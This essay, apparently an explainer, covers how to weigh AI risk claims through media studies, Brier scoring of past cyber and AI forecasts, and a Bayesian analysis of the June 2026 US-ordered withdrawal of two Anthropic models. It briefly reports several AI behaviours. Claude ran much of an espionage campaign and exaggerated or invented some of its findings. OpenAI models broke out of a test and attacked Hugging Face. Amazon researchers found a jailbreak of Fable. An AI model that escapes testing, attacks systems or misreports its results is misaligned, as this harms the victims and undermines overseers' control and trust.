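The closest comparison comes from Vicsek and colleagues. Among articles featuring only people with a stake in the product, 38 percent in the *New York Times* still stressed costs, compared with 7 percent in the *Wall Street Journal*. Editorial choice therefore seems to matter even when the sources are alike. But politics may not explain the gap, because the *Journal* is a business paper as well as a more conservative one, and its readers want to know what to invest in.

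A change of government would be a better test. In January 2025, a Republican administration turned against AI safety. If right-biased outlets then wrote less about extinction and left-biased outlets did not, the evidence about AI could hardly explain the difference. Readers' tastes might have shifted with their party, so the researcher would also need click figures from the outlets to check for that.

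Journalists can also serve an interest without sharing it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023. They found less hype than they expected and more drama, with newspapers presenting AI as an unavoidable force whose direction is uncertain. Magalhães thinks this sense of inevitability helps large technology companies, whatever the reporters intended.

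### Do stories about extinction distract readers?

Critics accuse AI companies of using talk of extinction to distract the public from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk distracts readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

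Participants in three groups saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across the groups.

Participants then rated AI's capability of causing various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and their impact if they occurred. If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should give those harms lower ratings. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating. The p-values account for the 69 hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance.

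| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
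| Impact, immediate risks | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. Six of the seven changes for immediate risks are also increases, whereas distraction would produce drops, though only one of the six is statistically significant. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold. It did not recur in the third experiment, where the published figures imply a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.3. A drop as large as 0.42 is therefore unlikely there, but a drop of 0.1 remains quite possible.

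Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took "existential" literally. Perhaps they found extinction hard to picture, or rated anything very bad near the top of the scale.

This is good evidence against the simple version of the accusation. Its main limit is that survey respondents don't have to choose between the dangers and can rate both a nine, while a newspaper has only one front page and a committee can hold only so many hearings. The experiment also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, not of months of coverage.

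*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted but doesn't settle the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. On institutions, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown as talk of extinction increased. That is reassuring, but both could have grown because AI became a bigger subject, and attention to immediate harms might have grown faster if it hadn't had to compete with talk of extinction.

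### Which warnings move people

In October 2025, campaigners tested which warnings would make Americans act, for example by signing a petition. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report the results in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want a public movement for stronger AI policy.

Researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 people. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, which ordinary ratings don't. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk ranked last overall.

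The method ranks messages only against one another, so the theme in last place may still persuade people. Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The test also took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation post, after which extinction may have felt less remote.

Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, but they recommend talking about jobs and children to create political demand for measures against AI risks in general. This reverses the usual accusation, because people who fear a catastrophe are proposing to campaign on present harms. Their worries about jobs and children may be sincere and well founded, but listeners can learn little about which danger is greatest from a theme that campaigners pick because it tests well.

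### Did coverage change in 2026?

The most direct evidence comes from CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for public relations clients. For *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), it evaluated 6,006 articles from January to June 2026 in 500 leading outlets across 45 markets. The share of optimistic articles fell to 47 percent, from 57 percent in 2025. The main worry in the coverage also shifted, from the loss of human oversight in 2025 to cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons in early 2026.

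Much of this fits events. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking results came out in April, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic put military AI in the headlines, and Sanchis mentions a war between the United States and Iran. The growth in stories about cybercrime is therefore consistent with the test results, but a half-year total can't show whether that growth began before or after Mythos. The 2025 study also covered 12,000 articles in 37 markets, so some of the drop in optimism may come from adding countries.

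Coverage of Anthropic suggests that conflict attracts reporters more than warnings do. The company had stressed safety for years, but in 2025 it received only 4 percent of the coverage of AI companies, against 22 percent for OpenAI, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026). Its visibility rose sharply after it clashed with the government. Sanchis credits the company for acting on its stated values, a lesson that suits CARMA because the firm has public relations clients. A fight between a famous company and the Pentagon would probably have made news whatever values were at stake.

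Almost half of the commentators in early 2026 were chief executives, who were among the least trusted sources in CARMA's survey of 6,300 people. Academics were the most trusted. Public trust in AI rose from 26 to 30 percent even as coverage became more negative, so readers don't simply adopt the tone of the news.

Good news about AI is also common enough to hide a rise in reports of harm. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. In Denmark, the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 47 percent of 498 articles about AI in companies as positive.

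Nobody seems to have published a study of news coverage from the months after June 2026, when AI agents broke into real systems and insiders' warnings of extinction became national news. Weekly story counts from a fixed set of outlets would show whether reporters followed the break-ins, the warnings or the election campaign. The same counts could test whether the distraction claim holds for editors, because they would show whether stories about bias and surveillance fell below their earlier trend in the weeks when extinction led the news.

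## Scoring past warnings and reassurances

Anyone can check a past warning against later events if it was specific enough to turn out wrong. To do this fairly, a reader writes down the prediction, its date and deadline, what would count as its coming true, and the probability the speaker gave. Public claims about AI often lack a deadline or a probability. It is best to fill these gaps before looking at what happened, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the interpretation that suits one side.

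If a speaker used words instead of numbers, the reader needs a fixed scale to convert the words into probabilities. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* sets out the scale that British intelligence analysts use. "Unlikely" means about 25 to 35 percent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely" 55 to 75, and "highly likely" 80 to 90. The guidance also warns analysts against phrases such as "Y might happen", which imply a judgement without stating one.

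### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts in 1950, and it works for any prediction with a probability:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

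The formula penalises exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. Someone who believes the chance of disaster is 30 percent but says 90 percent for effect can expect a score of 0.57, instead of 0.21 for saying 30 percent.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published both a warning and a reassurance in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. It warned that criminal use of AI was "highly likely" to increase by 2027, or about 85 percent. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) writes that the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September on November 24, 2026. Criminals were among those using the main tool involved, so the warning scores (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225. That is a very good score, but the prediction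 was fairly easy. A forecaster who assumed that the existing trend would continue, and said 95 percent, would have scored 0.0025.

The reassurance was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were "unlikely" to 2027, which means a probability of about 30 percent. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had broken out of a test attacked Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this the first publicly known attack of its kind by an autonomous AI system. If it counts as the kind of attack described in the reassurance, the reassurance scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it doesn't, and no other attack qualifies before the deadline, the score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

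This attack probably should count, because the NCSC had said that skilled humans would need to stay involved, and none directed it. But the NCSC was writing about hackers, not runaway tests, and did not define "advanced". Even a score of 0.49 wouldn't show that the agency forecasts badly, since about three in ten events it calls "unlikely" should happen.

### Was alarm about AI and cyberattack premature?

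Tom Johansmeyer's *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, called the alarm "premature securitisation". He compared it with the fear of cyberwar. Two RAND analysts declared in 1993 that cyberwar was coming, and some 20 years later the scholar Thomas Rid said it had never happened. Johansmeyer thought that hyperbole was a greater threat than AI. He called the chance of AI making a cyber catastrophe realistic "slim", but gave no number or deadline.

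He also complained that the warnings relied on words such as "could" and "may". That was true of many of them, but the NCSC had already published a firmer forecast in January 2024. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* said that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It added that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively.

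By that standard the evidence is mixed. The agency dealt with 89 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2024 and 204 the following year, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that the number fell to 80 in the year to August 2026. The increase came within the forecast period, and most of the decrease came after it. But the standard is poor because these totals do not separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

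One part of the 2024 forecast was too reassuring. The NCSC expected AI to give even highly capable states only "minimal uplift" in lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described Claude doing this for a group the company linked to the Chinese state. Claude tested stolen passwords across victims' systems and worked out what each one opened.

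Anthropic said that the group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while humans chose the targets and approved the main steps. It also reported that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, which remained "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". The hackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic predicted that their techniques would spread, but didn't say when.

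After the US senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation in response to Anthropic's cyberattack paper, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun said these people were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Some security practitioners had a narrower complaint. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant's objection that Anthropic had not given defenders a single technical clue for recognising the attackers.

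The prediction that the techniques would spread came true within about a year. In November 2026 the NCSC said that organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents run an intrusion. But it also said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, the tools were noisy and easy to detect, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which the agency published on its blog about a week later, describes what the newest models can do rather than what attackers had already done, so it does not contradict the earlier statement.

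Each side therefore did well on some of its claims:

- **The NCSC** was right in May 2025 that attackers would mainly improve existing methods rather than invent new ones. This was the most informative of the forecasts, because it disagreed with both the alarmists and the people who expected little change.
- **Anthropic** was right about the spread, although it gave no deadline or probability to score. The later attacks do not confirm its account of the 2025 campaign, including the figure of 80 to 90 percent, which still rests largely on its own word.
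- **Johansmeyer** was right that no catastrophe had occurred by early December 2026. He was too hopeful in suggesting that AI might favour defenders. An NCSC official concluded in September that it would help attackers more, at least in the short term.
- **LeCun** did not predict that attacks would stay rare, so their rise doesn't prove him wrong. He made an accusation about motive. Open models were still cheap and widely available a year later, but that shows only that any attempt to outlaw them had not succeeded.

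LeCun later made his accusation specific enough to check. At the VivaTech conference, he said companies such as Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. The state transparency laws that Anthropic backed don't fit that accusation well, but the federal blocking power it proposed could fit, depending on how the law treated open models.

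Deadlines also affect the verdict. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. A reader who scored the warning that day would have called it exaggerated, while one who waited until late November would have judged it much more favorably. Kevin Mandia, a cybersecurity executive, got the date wrong because his warning was too mild. In 2025 he forecast the first attack by an AI agent in 12 to 18 months, and Anthropic disclosed such an attack months ahead of that schedule.

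### The warning about GPT-2

In early 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by predicting the next word. It withheld the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", as quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). It then released larger and larger versions, which *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes as a way to gain time to study the risks and benefits. By August it had released one about half the size of the full model. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within months, but might reconsider if people used the smaller one maliciously.

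OpenAI released the full model in November. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had also released a language model in stages. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 did not come true as stated, but the nine months before the full release barely tested it, because most people could not get the full model. OpenAI had also predicted that the problems would grow as models improved, and they did. By January 2024 the NCSC was reporting that AI could already write convincing phishing messages, without the spelling mistakes that often give them away.

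OpenAI's conduct also fits sincere worry better than advertising. The company said in advance what evidence would change its plan, looked for that evidence, and released the model when it found none. The announcement still brought OpenAI much publicity, which could also have been a motive.

### How the forecasters did

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers had them debate each other and offered prizes for accuracy, hoping they would come to agree, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not.

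The institute has since scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Brier scores are calculated from those probabilities using the formula above.

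| Result | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Anyone who told the public in 2022 that AI was nowhere near solving olympiad problems would have had the best forecasters' support, and would have been wrong within three years. The forecasters' failure is clearer than that of the NCSC's "unlikely", because they gave a probability of only 2.3 percent, while "unlikely" allows for a higher one.

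But these four questions are among the ones the forecasters did worst on. Across all 38, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. They also overestimated progress in at least one technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. A group median is therefore a safer baseline than any one famous expert's opinion, but it can still miss a sudden advance.

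### What the scores leave out

If a prediction of extinction came true, no one would be left to score it. Survival so far is also weak evidence against a prediction of disaster in 2035. The tournament offered a possible way around this, which was to trust the extinction estimates of whoever did best on short-term questions. That didn't work, because the institute found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks.

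Even for smaller disasters, Brier scores barely penalize complacency. If an event has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, a forecaster who correctly says 5 percent can expect an average score of 0.0475, and one who calls the event impossible can expect 0.05. Telling the two forecasters apart would take a very long record.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. The record number of security fixes in the summer of 2026 may have delayed the rise in attacks, in which case the Five Eyes warning looked exaggerated in September partly because people had acted on it. Forecasters can guard against this by stating a condition, as the NCSC did in May 2025 when it saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed the same. If defences improve, that forecast doesn't apply and shouldn't be scored as wrong. A researcher could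 also compare organisations that acted on a warning with similar ones that ignored it. If the NCSC is right about good security practice, those that ignored the warning should suffer far more break-ins.

Famous cases are a biased sample. People remember the fears about GPT-2 and the doubts about the olympiad because both looked silly afterwards. A fairer method is to score every forecast in a document, including the dull ones, and compare the average score with that of a simple rule such as "the trend will continue".

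Accuracy doesn't prove sincerity either. If Anthropic wanted stricter rules, it would have had reason to predict more attacks, and the prediction would still have come true. The superforecasters had no obvious stake in how well AI did at mathematics, yet they were badly wrong.

### Predictions that can stand in

Since nobody can score the largest claims, people who disagree about them need shorter-term questions that they also disagree about. The NCSC provided one in November 2026, when it said attackers were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. Read as 85 percent, that forecast will score 0.02 if it comes true and 0.72 if it doesn't. Somebody should settle now what counts as "AI-powered" and whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2028. The time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by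 attackers is easier to measure. The NCSC said in 2025 that this gap had shrunk to days and would almost certainly shrink further.

One of the tournament's questions due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1 percent and experts 9 percent. A yes would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09. A question on which one side says 70 percent and the other 30 would be a better test, because either answer would favour one side by a ratio of about 2.3.

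Good measures for loss of control are how often models exceed their instructions in standard tests and how often monitors catch them. People who expect a catastrophe and people who expect ordinary engineering to solve the problem could both publish forecasts of these rates for 2028 today. The first group should predict that both rates will get worse as models become more capable, and the second that both will improve.

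## Combining the tests: the June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest AI models offline, then let them return less than three weeks later. Officials cited national security, and Anthropic said they were mistaken. Most of the documents that would show who was right are secret, and no single test settles the case, so a reader has to combine several weak tests.

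### The order and its lifting

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable was available to the public with heavy safeguards, while only a small group of trusted organisations received Mythos, for defensive security work. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable, a way of phrasing requests to get past its safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

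On June 12 officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

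Officials described the danger in two ways. In the letter, the danger was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. On the telephone, officials talked about the jailbreak, which concerns what the model will do for anyone who has it rather than who gets it.

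In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It said that applying the Fable standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

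The government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and agencies on June 26, and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier to screen requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding work. The company also agreed to do the following:

- Give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
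- Tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse.
- Provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- Work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

### Three explanations

Officials may have had evidence that the jailbreak gave hostile users something dangerous that they couldn't get elsewhere. They may have been continuing the hostility of the Pentagon dispute, in which the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Or they may have been improvising oversight, using whatever power was available because the new models alarmed them and they had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak.

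The policy record supports the improvisation explanation. Ten days before the letter, Trump signed an order on advanced AI that ruled out mandatory licensing, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the month as "a blur of zigs and zags". But a disorderly government can still be right about a danger, or act vindictively, so it helps to write down what each explanation predicts before weighing the details.

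| Evidence | Real finding predicts | Hostility predicts | Improvisation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known capability | The jailbreak does what weaker models can't | Any flaw will do | Officials can't tell a minor flaw from a grave one |
| Timing | Action soon after the finding | Action whenever an excuse appears | Action soon after an alarm |
| OpenAI's next model | Same limits at the same capability | No limits | Some limits, by a different route |
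| Legal tool | Covers the stated danger | Hurts the company | Whatever is available |
| Reversal | After a fix | Slow, or at a high price | Once the two sides agree a procedure |
| Official silence | Secret evidence | No evidence to show | No written standard to show |

### Weighing the evidence

Each item below gets an illustrative likelihood ratio relative to improvisation. For example, a ratio of 0.5 for hostility means that the evidence is half as probable under hostility as under improvisation.

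**Known capability.** Nobody disputes that Mythos 5 is very good at hacking, but the two sides disagree about whether the jailbreak unlocked that ability in Fable. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. These are the company's own tests, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. The administration says, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock the model's full hacking abilities. A White House official told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*,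 that they had run the findings past the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". Public evidence this ordinary might have a probability of 0.2 if the finding was real and 0.6 under either of the other explanations. The ratio is therefore 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33, for a real finding and 1 for hostility.

**Timing.** The order came a day after Jassy's call, which fits both a real finding and improvisation. It fits hostility less well, because hostile officials could have acted at any time since February and relations had been improving. But the NSA was reportedly pushing for export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of ties to China. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly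 Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that this account came from anonymous sources in the *Washington Post*, whose owner is also Amazon's executive chairman. If the account is accurate, it explains the letter's references to foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does, and it points to a security grievance unrelated to the Pentagon. The ratios are 1 for a real finding and 0.5 for hostility.

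**GPT-5.6.** On June 13 an administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. Less than two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) rates the model as competitive with Mythos Preview on a hacking benchmark. About 20 government-approved companies got access on June 26, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9 after more testing. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the episode as the answer to whether Anthropic had been singled out. OpenAI got a request instead of a legal threat, but it had been showing officials the model for a month and hadn't yet released it. A government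 that only wanted to hurt Anthropic would probably have left its main rival alone, so hostility gets 0.33 and a real finding gets 1.

**Fit between rule and danger.** According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but it restricted all foreign nationals and didn't explain which military uses the models enabled. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that an American could still have questioned the model and forwarded the answers abroad. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. But a lawyer quoted in Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026) thinks officials must have known that the order would force a complete shutdown. The shutdown did remove the alleged danger, and an official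 with a real fear and no suitable law might well use an unsuitable one. A real finding gets 0.5 and hostility gets 1.

**Speed of reversal.** The government lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had dealt with the reported flaw. This is roughly what we would expect if the finding was real. But the new classifier targets only one technique, and Anthropic itself says that probably no model can be made immune to all jailbreaks, so officials who feared jailbreaks in general had little new reason to lift the controls. Hostile officials would have had even less reason, though they might have settled for concessions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and badly needed to end its dispute with the government, as Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A real finding gets 0.8 and hostility gets 0.4.

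**Official silence.** The government did not publish the order, its reason or its legal basis, according to Just Security. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing center. The administration also reportedly kept secret its August framework for advanced models, which applies to every developer, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This much silence is about equally likely under all three explanations, so both ratios are 1.

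The table also contains more generous ratios, which the next part explains.

| Evidence | Real finding | Hostility | Real finding, generous | Hostility, generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known capability | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Timing | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Fit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Reversal | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Silence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.44 | 1.15 |

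If the three explanations start out equally probable, their final probabilities are proportional to the products, scaled so that improvisation is 1. On the first estimates, the products add up to 1 + 0.13 + 0.07 = 1.2, so the final probability of improvisation is 1 / 1.2, or 83 percent. Multiplying this way assumes that, under any one explanation, each item is independent of the others.

### How far the answer depends on the numbers

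A defender of the administration would reject several of these ratios, arguing that the NSA may have seen more in Amazon's report than the public has. The defender would add that officials announced a rule about Mythos-level models and then applied it to OpenAI, had no better legal tool, and lifted the controls once the flaw was fixed. Someone who suspects a vendetta would say that a flaw this trivial looks like an excuse, that the polite request to OpenAI helped hide the motive, and that the order did Anthropic as much damage as possible while it prepared to sell shares.

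| Ratios used | Real finding | Hostility | Improvisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 11% | 6% | 83% |
| Generous to a real finding | 57% | 3% | 40% |
| Generous to hostility | 6% | 50% | 44% |
| Generous to both | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| First estimates, but hostility starts at 60% and the others at 20% each | 10% | 15% | 75% |

The 83 percent therefore depends heavily on the choice of ratios. None of the generous ratios is absurd, and with both sets together the evidence hardly favors any explanation over the others. Of the two alternatives to improvisation, hostility reaches 50 percent only after changes to five of the six ratios. But changing just the ratio for known capability, from 0.33 to 3, would raise the probability of a real finding from 11 to 53 percent. Most of the remaining doubt is about what Amazon's researchers found.

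### Mistakes that would distort the result

It is easy to count one fact twice. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report. Anthropic had shown her the report, so her opinion and Anthropic's tests concern the same few flaws. Counting them as two separate items at 0.33 each would cut the probability of a real finding from 11 to 4 percent. The administration's evidence from "five other companies" may also repeat Amazon's, because nobody has said publicly whether those companies found their own jailbreaks or passed on Amazon's. And a reader who starts with hostility at 60 percent because of the Pentagon dispute has already counted that dispute, so Hegseth's post celebrating the export controls adds rather little.

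The NSA may have had good evidence, as it did when it urged faster encryption changes in December, and the refusal to publish doesn't show that it had none. But a reader can't give full weight to "proof" that no outsider has seen.

The three explanations also leave out mixed motives. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that even if the security concern was legitimate, the order "still smacks of an ongoing vendetta against Anthropic". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complained that colleagues now regretted wanting to give the company a chance, though a White House official denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. Officials could have been truly alarmed, had no procedure, and also distrusted this company more than others. That mixture fits the six items about as well as improvisation alone. If it is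 added as a fourth explanation with the same starting probability and a product of 1, it and improvisation each end at 45 percent.

Separating the technical explanation from the political one would require knowing whether the government would have done the same to a company it trusted. OpenAI is the closest comparison, but officials reached it before it released its model. Sacks, the former White House adviser, says that Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sources close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. If Sacks is right, the harsher treatment may reflect what Anthropic did that day more than an old grudge.

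Readers also tend to test only the side they distrust. Anthropic had a very valuable product to get back on sale, so its reassurances need the same scrutiny as the government's alarm. On June 12 it said the jailbreak had been used to identify minor flaws. On June 30 it disclosed that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Its later tests suggest this mattered little, but the early account was more reassuring. Anthropic's sources also disagree about whether the government approved Fable's release beforehand or merely did not object.

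The same test applies to Sacks. In mid-June he defended the action against Anthropic and said the jailbreak enabled a "cyber weapon". By the end of the month, after the limits also applied to OpenAI, he was warning that America would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The change looks like a double standard, although he may have accepted a single exception but objected to a general policy.

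### The documents that would settle it

On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would lead the department to lift it. The answers should be in a few sets of records:

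- Amazon's report and the NSA's check of it. These would replace the guess about known capability, the ratio that matters most.
- CAISI's test results, with dates. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they had already told Lutnick so by June 12, a real finding would be hard to believe.
- Drafts of the letter and officials' messages from late May onwards. A draft older than Fable would show that the jailbreak was at most the final trigger, and the messages might show whether the Pentagon dispute came up.
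- Notes of the calls with Amodei, and the government's replies to Anthropic's notices before the release.
- The criteria for lifting the controls and for ending the limits on GPT-5.6. One written test for both companies would favour a real finding, while no written test would favour improvisation. A White House official insisted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI had never needed permission, so the second set may not exist.

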